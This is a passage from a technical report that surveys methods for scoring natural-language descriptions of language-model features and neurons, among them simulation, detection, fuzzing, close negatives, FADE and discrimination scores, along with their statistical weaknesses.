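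The test used summaries of US bills with known differences. In the hardest version, bills on social policy made up 20% of one set and 80% of the other, and the task was to find which subtopics distinguished the sets within each social-policy topic. An F1 score measured how closely the texts covered by the generated descriptions matched those covered by the true ones. Ordinary HypotheSAEs scored 0.23 and the adjusted version 0.53, while an explainer that received examples of exactly the right contrast scored 0.68. A language model scored 0.09 without the texts' topics and 0.08 when it was shown each text's topic and asked to take it into account.

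Subtracting averages doesn't work if the difference changes direction between groups. In another test, subtopics that were typical of one set before 2011 were typical of the other set afterwards. The adjusted method scored 0.34, no better than ordinary HypotheSAEs, which scored 0.36. A method that let each feature have a different effect in each period scored 0.58, but it had done no better than ordinary HypotheSAEs in the first test.

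The adjustment changed less on real data. Xu and colleagues generated ten descriptions with each method for speeches in Congress and ten for math lessons. Eight of the ten adjusted descriptions for Congress and seven of the ten for lessons closely matched unadjusted ones. For the lessons, the adjustment removed, for example, a description about handing out papers and putting away materials, and added one about students explaining concepts to each other. Experts rated the new descriptions somewhat more useful than the ones they replaced (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.5), but there were only five descriptions per method and two experts per dataset. The method also can only adjust for covariates that researchers specify.

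### Testing many descriptions at once

Testing descriptions on held-out texts helps rule out those that fit only the original sample, but when many descriptions are tested, some will pass by chance. If 1,000 descriptions reflect no real difference, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% significance threshold.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but with 10,000 features, each one needs a p-value below 0.000005. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) proposes a more lenient guarantee, which limits the chance of k or more false positives for a k that the researcher chooses. He tests thousands of features this way, asks a language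 model to describe only those that pass, and then checks the descriptions on reserved texts, because a feature can differ between two sets even if its description is wrong.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead sets a limit, q, on the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/m, and passes every result up to and including that one.

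Zhong and colleagues used this procedure in 2023 with q = 10%. Their system had produced 3,296 descriptions, of which they chose 21 for human testing and kept 13. The weakest result they kept, a difference of 0.03 in how often news headlines from two years mentioned disasters and crimes, had a p-value of 7.0%. The cut-off for the 13th of 21 results is 13/21 × 10%, or 6.2%, so only 12 would pass under the standard rule. The guarantee doesn't cover the thousands of descriptions they didn't test.

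None of these corrections determines the right level of abstraction. With 400 stories from each model and the same percentages as before, "dog", "pet" and "animal" would all pass even at a threshold of 0.1%, because all three really are more common in A's stories.

### Why a valid difference may not be a cause

A high score on reserved texts shows that, according to the judge, a property is more common in one source than in the other, but it doesn't show why. In the 2023 work, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned "children or family" more often than men's, with a validity of 0.08. Zhong and colleagues point out that women might mention people of all kinds more often. The narrower description would then be true and pass every held-out test, even though the difference wouldn't be specific to family.

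Random assignment can justify a claim about what caused a difference between sets of texts. In one of Carlson's examples, a researcher gives information to randomly chosen participants and compares what everyone writes afterwards. If those who received the information write about politics more often, the information caused the difference. Similarly, if two models answer the same questions, differences in their answers beyond random variation come from the models. But this comparison doesn't show which part of a model's training was responsible, or which property of a question triggers the behavior.

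Ordinary datasets don't contain the answers to such questions, because they don't record what would have happened if something had been different. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) therefore tests explainers on artificial data with known causal mechanisms. A proposal can name the right variables and still be wrong about the conditions, direction or size of an effect.

The 2022 study includes a small example of the additional evidence that a causal claim needs. The system found that the spam in a popular dataset contained more links. To test whether a classifier trained on the dataset relied on links, Zhong and colleagues gave it ten of their own messages about research, all with links. It classified all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links and changed nothing else.

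## Scoring a description by how well it predicts activations

Deleting the links from ten messages showed that the spam classifier relied on links, but nobody could write such edits by hand for millions of features. Researchers usually score descriptions of units automatically instead, based on how well a judge can use them to predict activations in new texts. The common scores differ in what the judge predicts and which texts it receives. The choice of texts largely determines whether a score can show that a description is too broad.

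### Simulation

The 2023 method from OpenAI, called simulation, asks for the most detailed predictions: an activation for every token. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predicted ones c:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σ_a σ_c)

Here ā and c̄ are averages, σ_a and σ_c are standard deviations, and n is the number of tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

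Suppose we test the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't" on two texts, "don't stop now" and "the bus stop is closed". The model predicts an activation in both texts from the description "stop", but the feature fires only in the first. The correlation is 0.65, counting each word as one token. If we replace the second text with "the bus is late today", the same description gets a correlation of 1. Simulation can therefore penalize a description for being too broad, but only if the test includes texts that the description wrongly covers.

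According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the 2023 work, neurons in layer 10 had an average score of only 0.147. Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to predict a number for every token.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions, which cost less. In their detection test, the judge picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked words activate the feature. A description such as "cookery" might help a judge find the right texts but not the right words, so it could do well at detection and badly at fuzzing.

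Some researchers report the judge's accuracy, and others report the AUC, which is the chance that the judge rates a random activating example above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures when the two kinds of example are equally common.

EleutherAI, the research group whose software many of these studies use, recommends looking for both high recall and high precision, but a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts doesn't measure precision. If f is the share of non-activating texts that the description covers, then

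accuracy = (recall + 1 − f) / 2

Expected accuracy equals (1 + V)/2, where V is the validity score used for comparing two sets of texts, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a unit that fires on one text in 10,000, the description with a validity of 0.99 and a precision of about 1% would have an expected accuracy of 99.5%.

### Grading only the texts that activate a feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a third kind of score for features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave Claude 3 Opus a proposed description and texts that activated the feature, and asked it to grade the match from 0 to 3. A grade of 0 meant the feature was completely irrelevant to the text, and 3 meant it "cleanly identifies the activating text". They chose four features with simple interpretations, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

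They called the result "specificity", meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, which this report calls recall. Because the grades cover weak activations as well as strong ones, they can show that a description is too narrow.

A test that uses only texts that activate a feature can't reveal that a description is too broad. If the feature activates on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, "San Francisco landmarks" is true of every text in the test. A strict grader might mark the description down for being vague, but the test contains no texts about Alcatraz that don't activate the feature, so the grader has no evidence that the description covers too much.

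### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues, who used the pets neuron to illustrate recall and precision, also built a general check for any score. It starts with a unit and a correct description, and records which inputs the description covers. They then damage that record in two ways:

- The missing-labels test removes each covered input with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow.
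- The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the description covers about twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad.

A good score should fall in both tests. They rescaled all the scores to a common range and measured the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

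The table shows the results on real units for 11 of the 18 scores.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
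| correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and the accuracy on non-activating inputs, so a detection test with equal numbers of each estimates it directly. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the judge's threshold for saying yes falls.

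None of the other seven scores passed. One is the difference between a unit's average activation on inputs that the description covers and its average on all other inputs. It fails to detect descriptions that are too narrow. If a unit responds to pets, for example, "dog" and "pet" both pick out inputs with high activations. Researchers often use this score with texts or images that a model generated to fit the description. The record of covered inputs is then incomplete, because nobody has labeled the ordinary comparison inputs that may also fit the description.

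Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that units fire rarely. Oikarinen and colleagues derived how much each score changes for a unit that perfectly matches its concept. For a unit that fires on one input in 1,000, the scores fall from 1 by these amounts:

| Score | Half of the covered inputs missing | Twice as many inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
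| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| intersection over union | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes because the unit is inactive on nearly all inputs, and both damaged descriptions still get almost all of those right. Balanced accuracy gives the activating inputs half of the weight, so it drops sharply when the description leaves some of them out. But it hardly changes when the description wrongly covers one more input in 1,000, because the description still gets 99.9% of the non-activating inputs right.

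Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 neurons from an image model, using categories from WordNet because real broader categories don't consist of random inputs. The same five scores passed. Some others improved but still failed; AUC, for example, rose from 17% to 52%.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on all inputs averaged 0.88, the best of any score, and correlation on top and random inputs averaged 0.66. Cosine similarity came second with 0.87, but it became almost useless when they added 1 to every activation in one network, a change that needn't affect how the network works. Most of the units were in the final layer of a network, and they warn that hidden units may behave differently. They also consider passing the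 missing-labels and extra-labels tests necessary but not sufficient for a good score.

### Why top and random texts hide excess breadth

The original simulation score used correlation, which passes both tests on a representative sample, but the score fails because its sample was not representative. OpenAI drew half of the test texts from the unit's strongest activations and half at random, since a purely random sample might contain no activating texts. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones.

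Suppose a description covers twice as many texts as it should. The 25 top texts can't reveal the mistake, because the description is true of them. Only a random text that the description wrongly covers can reveal it. If the unit fires on a share γ of texts, the wrongly covered texts are also a share γ of the total, and the chance that 25 random texts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − γ)²⁵.

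| How often the unit fires | Calculated chance of drawing a wrongly covered text | How often the score fell in the simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 text in 10 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

For a unit that fires on one text in 1,000, the correct description and one twice as broad get the same score about 97% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found high error rates even in descriptions with very high simulation scores.

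Top texts can also make a description that is too narrow look accurate, if the unit responds more weakly to things the description leaves out. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore repeated its simulation test with random excerpts only. Scores were significantly lower than with top and random excerpts together, but the features still scored better than the alternatives tested, especially in the early layers.

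One way to reduce the bias is to keep the extra activating texts but weight the results by how common each kind of text is. Suppose a description covers all 50 activating texts in a test and one of 50 random non-activating ones, for an accuracy of 99%. If the unit fires on one text in 10,000, a million texts would include 100 that activate it and about 20,000 that the description wrongly covers, so the estimated precision is about 0.5%.

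Weighting removes the bias but can't make up for a small sample. Even if the description covered none of the 50 random texts, it might still wrongly cover up to about 6% of all texts, and its precision could be below 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that its precision is at least one half, we would need about 30,000 random texts without a mistake. We would need far fewer texts if we chose ones that the description covers and checked whether the unit fires on them. Huang and colleagues measured precision this way on generated texts, measured recall on existing texts, and combined the two into an F1 score.

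### How much the scores vary by chance

A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the description. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variation that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature kept its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell gives the figure for Pythia and then for Apertus.

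| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| the random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| the explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| the wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly affected the simulation and detection scores, but it changed the fuzzing scores a lot. Drawing different activating examples from the same texts made all three scores unreliable. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random sets would. The results for different collections of text are harder to interpret, since a feature may really behave differently in computer code than in Wikipedia. But reliability was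 also poor between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is less plausible.

Average scores are much steadier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the detection test from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, five times on one autoencoder. The average was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so this noise would be unlikely to produce a difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders. Even so, the score couldn't reliably distinguish four similar autoencoders, because retraining with a different random seed changed it more than the difference in design did.

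These results are compatible because variation in individual features' scores largely cancels out in an average. That variation still matters for choosing a level of abstraction, since the choice is made one feature at a time. If "dog" scores 0.85 on one set of examples and "pet" scores 0.80 on another, the difference may come entirely from the examples. Testing both descriptions on the same examples avoids this problem, though the examples still have to include other pets and other animals.

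### Scores for random networks

If a high score showed that a feature reflected something the model had learned, features of an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each ordinary model and on versions with random parameters, then scored the descriptions of 100 features per autoencoder.

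In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control experiment fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word looked different each time it occurred. The features found in this control scored close to chance. The high scores for random networks therefore depended on each word having a consistent representation. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers, and an autoencoder can find a feature for that word.

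In the published examples, one feature from an untrained network had "trainers" as the activating word in its three strongest excerpts, which were about staff at a tennis club, medical training devices and running shoes. The explainer's description began "Nouns denoting people who train others" and went on to units of measurement and abbreviations. The description leaves out the shoes and adds at least two categories that none of the excerpts supports. Another feature's three strongest excerpts all had "small" as the activating word, and its description was about adjectives of size and the things they describe. If the feature responds only to "small", this description is far too broad, but testing it on random texts with random words marked would rarely reveal that.

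Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random versions. Some of the trained model's features responded to many different words and still had descriptions that scored well. In the random versions, features that responded to more words generally had lower-scoring descriptions. The average score doesn't show this difference, because descriptions of a feature for one word and a feature for an abstract idea can both score 0.9.

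In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a related check. They kept the trained language model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In their most successful version, the decoder's direction for each feature had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. They calculated that such a direction would almost never match any particular concept in the model. Yet the descriptions of these features were right 87% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary autoencoders. They ran the test only once, on 200 features per autoencoder, with 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature.

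### Replies in defense of the scores

Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does something simple that a sparse autoencoder can describe correctly, so they don't conclude that autoencoders are useless. If a feature fires on "trainers" and its description is "the word 'trainers'", the description should score highly whether or not the network was trained. The random baselines are therefore evidence against using the scores to show that a model has learned something complicated, but weaker evidence against using them to check what a feature responds to.

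Training could also change the partly random autoencoders more than the word "random" suggests. The limit on each decoder direction allowed up to 36% of its squared length to come from training. More importantly, the encoder determines when a feature fires, and in this version training could change the encoder freely. That makes it less surprising that the features fired on recognizable kinds of text. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

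Other comparisons show large differences. Heap and colleagues mention work from 2023 in which the scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and in their own tests the gap was wider for small models than for large ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a detection test to compare neurons in ordinary networks with those in a network that allows only a few to be active at once. The sparse network scored 0.866, while an ordinary network of the same width scored 0.667 and a narrower one with the same prediction error scored 0.605. Random guessing would score 0.5. These differences are much larger than the noise Chanin measured, and they suggest that the sparse neurons have patterns that are easier to describe.

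*Sparse Transformer* also defends the score because it agrees closely with human assessments. That agreement supports using the score to find out whether a unit has a recognizable pattern. It is weaker evidence about whether the description is too broad, because people often judge units in a similar way, by looking at the strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a score that passes both of their tests. The detection test in *Sparse Transformer* gave the judge ten activating and ten silent examples per neuron. For a neuron that fires on one text in 1,000, ten random texts would expose a description twice as broad as it should be only about 1% of the time.

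## Tests with near misses and look-alike features

Ten random texts seldom show that a description is too broad, because few of them resemble the texts that activate the unit. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", a random text probably won't contain "stop". "The bus stop is closed" is a much harder test. It is a close negative, meaning a text that resembles the activating texts but doesn't activate the feature.

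### What close negatives change

Suppose we test descriptions of this feature on ten texts that activate it, half with "don't stop" and half with "can't stop", and ten that don't activate it. The table shows the accuracy of a judge who applies each description perfectly.

| Description | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with other uses of "stop" as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 50% |
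| "stop" after "don't" | 75% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100% | 100% |

The overly broad description ties with the correct one and beats the overly narrow one when the negatives are random, but it comes last when they are close.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) introduced a way to find close negatives automatically by looking for sentences similar to those that activate the feature. They report that these negatives refute descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad.

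Ma and colleagues also changed how the explainer writes descriptions. It writes each description as separate components instead of a single phrase and revises it over several rounds, exploring alternative revisions as branches of a tree. For the "stop" feature, one branch might add "as a verb" and another "after a negative word", and the explainer could then continue from whichever did better. Separate components are useful for polysemantic units because the explainer can correct the "legal clauses" component without changing the "birds" component. The researchers found that both the component format and the tree search improved the descriptions.

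Sometimes a dataset contains no near misses. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" occurs nowhere else in the dataset, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of its description. No search of that dataset will reveal the mistake, so somebody has to write a new sentence, such as "Ask Tom". The same paper checked descriptions against regular expressions, which are exact text search patterns. The descriptions were nearly perfect for about half of the features, with F1 scores of at least 99.5%, and too broad to varying degrees for the rest.

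Near misses can also reveal inputs that a description wrongly leaves out. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to a language model, each meant to fire on a single trigger, such as the code 864. The additions with numeric triggers fired on 95.3% of new prompts containing their own code and on only 0.1% of prompts with other codes. But they fired on 4.5% of prompts with codes chosen as near misses, even though the training included near misses to prevent this. The description "the code 864" would therefore look almost exact if it were tested on random codes, but near misses show that it is slightly too narrow.

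A score based on close negatives doesn't estimate how often a description will be wrong in ordinary use. If a unit fires on all pets except goldfish, and goldfish make up 5 of every 1,000 mentions of pets, the description "pet" has a precision of 99.5%. A test with ten pet texts that activate the unit and ten goldfish texts would give the same description an accuracy of 50%. The precision is more relevant for predicting the unit's behavior on typical text, and the test accuracy is more relevant for learning about exceptions to the description.

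Random negatives remain common. *DECODE* (2026), a tool released in November 2026 for diagnosing faulty descriptions, still uses them for its scores.

Negatives should also match the activating texts in ways unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia in which every activating excerpt had 17 tokens, with the strongest activation on the ninth. The marks in the other excerpts had no fixed relation to the feature's peak, so a simple rule could tell many of the excerpts apart without using the description. Three of the four public systems it examined contained a similar clue. In OpenAI's 2023 data, for example, predicting activity in the first five excerpts and none in the rest gave a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations.

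### FADE's four measures

Another way to expose a broad description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the unit. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine this test with three others:

- Clarity compares texts that a language model wrote to fit the description with random ordinary texts. It is high if the written texts activate the unit much more strongly.
- Responsiveness uses only ordinary texts, some from the unit's strongest activations and some from lower levels. A judge rates whether each text expresses the concept, and the measure is high if the texts that do have stronger activations.
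- Purity uses the same ratings, but is high only if nearly all of the strongest activations come from texts that express the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The formula for clarity and responsiveness is |2 × AUC − 1|, where AUC is the chance that a text expressing the concept activates the unit more strongly than a text that doesn't. For a unit that is either on or off, this is the difference between the share of texts with the concept that turn it on and the share of texts without the concept that do.

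Purity is the average precision:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

The sum runs over activation thresholds, from highest to lowest. At each threshold j, rⱼ is the share of texts expressing the concept whose activations are above the threshold, and pⱼ is the share of texts with activations above the threshold that express the concept. Puri and colleagues treat the unit as a detector for the concept, so their precision, pⱼ, is measured in the opposite direction from the precision defined for the pets neuron. pⱼ falls when the unit fires on texts that the description doesn't cover.

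The next table applies these measures to imaginary on-or-off units and 1,000 ordinary texts. In the case where the description is too narrow, the unit fires on 20 texts and the description covers ten of them. For "animals", the unit fires on ten texts, and the description covers those and 20 others. A third of the written texts are about pets. For "belts", the unit fires on ten texts, all using the idiom, and no other ordinary text mentions a belt. None of the written texts use the idiom.

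| What the unit fires on | Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds and legal clauses | birds | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| pets | dogs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| pets | animals | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| "under someone's belt" | belts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pets | bridges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Low purity alone therefore suggests that the description is too narrow, but the measures can't show whether the unit responds to several unrelated concepts or to one broader concept. "Animals" lowers all three measures. The last description, "bridges", is wrong, and all three measures are close to zero.

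Puri and colleagues found similar patterns in real features. One feature's description captured its main concept but had low purity because the feature was polysemantic. Another's description was too broad and had low responsiveness and purity. They also describe a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but whose description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, and only clarity revealed the mistake.

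This makes clarity the most useful of the four for finding context that a description has left out, but the score depends on what the language model happens to write. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that a model asked to write texts for "stop" might use only phrases with "don't", and an overly broad description would then pass.

Puri and colleagues also tested published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. The 10% with the highest simulation scores did only marginally better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Descriptions from their own explainer had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. That comparison somewhat favors their explainer, because they had used FADE's results to improve its prompts.

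FADE also discards many borderline cases. The judge rates a concept as absent, partly expressed or clearly expressed in each text, and the calculations leave out the middle group, where near misses are especially likely to fall. In one comparison of judges, GPT-4o rated the concept as partly expressed in 24,766 texts and clearly expressed in 19,716. GPT-4o mini, which Puri and colleagues used for most of their experiments, agreed with GPT-4o on 44.8% of the partly expressed cases.

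For faithfulness, let R₀ be the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R the highest share at any other setting. Then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

or zero if R is lower than R₀. If the share rises from 10% to 46%, for example, faithfulness is 0.36/0.90, or 0.4. A description can be exactly right about which inputs activate a unit and still score zero, because the unit may affect the output in some other way.

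### Training the explainer on activations

*SAEExplainer* uses written texts to train the explainer as well as to test it. The explainer receives the feature's direction inside the model instead of excerpts. After learning the format from Neuronpedia's descriptions, it goes through two rounds of the following steps:

1. The explainer writes several candidate descriptions of a feature.
2. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate.
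3. Each candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
4. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate and less likely to write a lower-scoring one. Where possible, the rejected candidate is the best of those that fall short by a set margin, so that it is a plausible mistake.

For the feature that Neuronpedia had mislabeled as web development instructions, a text based on the old label produced an activation of 0. A text based on the new description, which mentions Dart, produced an activation of 135.54, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.589.

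This is strong evidence that the old label was wrong, but weaker evidence that the new one is at the right level. The new description also includes a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts, all of which appeared in the text. A plain sentence about Dart would better test whether the feature responds to the language in general or only to some of these details.

The training score has a similar limitation because only the highest activation counts. For a feature that fires most strongly on dogs, "dogs", "pets" and "animals" can all score equally well if at least one text for each mentions a dog. A description scores badly only if none of its texts activates the feature strongly, so the score is good at rejecting descriptions that are completely wrong but doesn't measure how much they leave out or wrongly cover.

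*SAEExplainer* also reports generative accuracy, which measures how well the descriptions help another model write texts that activate the feature. Its explainer scored highest in all six tests, which covered two layers in each of three models. Its scores ranged from 27% to 58%, compared with 19% to 56% for the best alternative and 16% to 38% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions.

Texts that activate a feature more strongly don't necessarily help an explainer describe it better. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write texts that activate a given direction as strongly as possible. A batch of eight texts activated the intended feature 89% of the time, and for 30% of features the batch exceeded the strongest activation found in a collection of ordinary text. Yet an explainer that read these texts wrote worse descriptions than one that read ordinary excerpts. The written texts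 were also less varied, which would make it harder to see how broadly a concept applies.

### One label for many features

All these tests consider one feature at a time. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) instead looked for descriptive collision, where different features have the same description. McCann used short labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

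McCann measured how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits, which is like the answers to 9.5 yes-or-no questions. If n features share a label, knowing the label leaves log₂ n bits unknown. The average over all N features is

bits left = Σ (n/N) log₂ n

where the sum runs over the labels. This comes to 2.85 bits, so an average label conveys 6.65 of the 9.5 bits and leaves a choice equivalent to about seven features. "Plural nouns" leaves 6.7 bits unknown and accounts for about a third of the total loss.

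The researchers often knew more than they put in the label. They noted that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, some in scientific writing and some mainly on the objects of prepositions. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". Keeping these notes with the labels would remove some of the ambiguity without extra work.

The figures probably overstate how common the problem is elsewhere. The labels came from a project that studied, among other things, how models make verbs agree with their subjects, and 13 of the 15 most common labels are about singular or plural forms. A random sample of features would be more varied. McCann expects automated descriptions to collide even more often, but didn't test this. Automated descriptions are often longer than these labels, which averaged three words, so exact repeats may be rarer, but many could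 still mean the same thing.

### The discrimination score

To penalize shared descriptions, McCann proposes testing whether a description can distinguish a feature from others that fire on many of the same texts. The procedure for a feature f is:

1. Choose the k features most similar to f. Similarity is the number of texts on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
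2. For each similar feature g, pair a text that activates only f with one that activates only g.
3. Ask a judge how likely each text is to activate f, based on f's description.
4. Calculate how often the judge gives the higher probability to the text that activates f, then average this over all k similar features.

Suppose two features resemble the "stop" feature, one that fires on bus stops and one that fires on expressions such as "never give up". With the description "stop", the judge can't choose between "can't stop" and "the next bus stop", which gives a score of 0.5 if a tie counts as half. The judge can tell "can't stop" from "never give up", which gives a score of 1 and an average of 0.75. The description "refusing to give up" would also average 0.75, but it would score 1 against the bus-stop feature and 0.5 against the other. "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" would score 1 against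 both. The separate scores are more informative than the average because they show which distinction a description is missing.

With eight similar features and four pairs for each, scoring one description takes 64 judgments. McCann hasn't tried the score on real features. EleutherAI experimented with a related idea earlier, in 2024, taking counterexamples from features with similar directions, but its method didn't fully account for features that fire together.

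The score has particular trouble when similar features differ in their level of abstraction. Suppose one feature fires on dogs and a similar one fires on all pets. No text activates the dog feature without also activating the pet feature, so there are no pairs to compare. Real features are rarely nested so neatly, but the closer they come to it, the fewer pairs are available. Close negatives avoid this problem because a text about a cat shows that "pet" is too broad for the dog feature, whatever other features the text activates.

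McCann also suggests dividing a description's detection score by the number of features that share it, a correction that takes less work. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. But the result depends on how many other features somebody has labeled, and changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" would restore the original score without making the description more precise.

### When a shared label is harmless

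A label can apply to many features and still be accurate. McCann acknowledges that a model may represent the same concept in several layers, in which case we learn something about the model from the repeated label. Of the 106 labels that occurred more than once, 60 appeared in at least two layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features came from 18 places in the two models, an average of between five and six per place. Adding the location to the label would therefore help a lot but wouldn't make it unique.

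If two features have the same description but fire on different texts, the description must be wrong about at least one of them. Close negatives could show this. For example, "the dogs barked" would show that "plural nouns" is too broad for a feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra. McCann proves that detection scoring gives two features the same score if they have the same description and fire on the same test texts. But that result also covers pairs that fire on the same texts outside the test, and a shared description can be exactly right for both features in such a pair.

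Collision is therefore not a separate kind of error about which inputs activate a feature. Counting repeated labels is still a quick way to find descriptions worth checking, since it doesn't require running the model. The differences between features that share a label also matter when editing one of them. If removing one "plural nouns" feature has no effect, the model may still rely on the other 100.

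### Faults in the unit

A low score can mean that a good unit has a bad description or that no short description would fit the unit. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that scores based on descriptions make these two cases hard to tell apart. A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, reports a manual check of 50 features from a Gemma 2 autoencoder in which 38% of the descriptions failed. The failed descriptions were too broad, too narrow, factually wrong, hard to read, or about the input when the feature was about predicting the output.

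One way to test a unit without a description is to have a language model write texts similar to those that activate it, then count how many of the new texts also activate it. In tests on autoencoders with up to a million features, larger autoencoders did worse on average. A low count suggests that the boundary between texts that activate the unit and texts that don't would be hard to put into words, though the language model may also have missed what the examples had in common.

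Polysemantic units, which respond to several concepts, are easier to describe if the explainer can use more than one phrase. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorted them into five groups by meaning and had a language model describe each group. They then measured how similar the descriptions were and treated low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. One neuron in GPT-2 XL received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had thought it might respond to a single concept.

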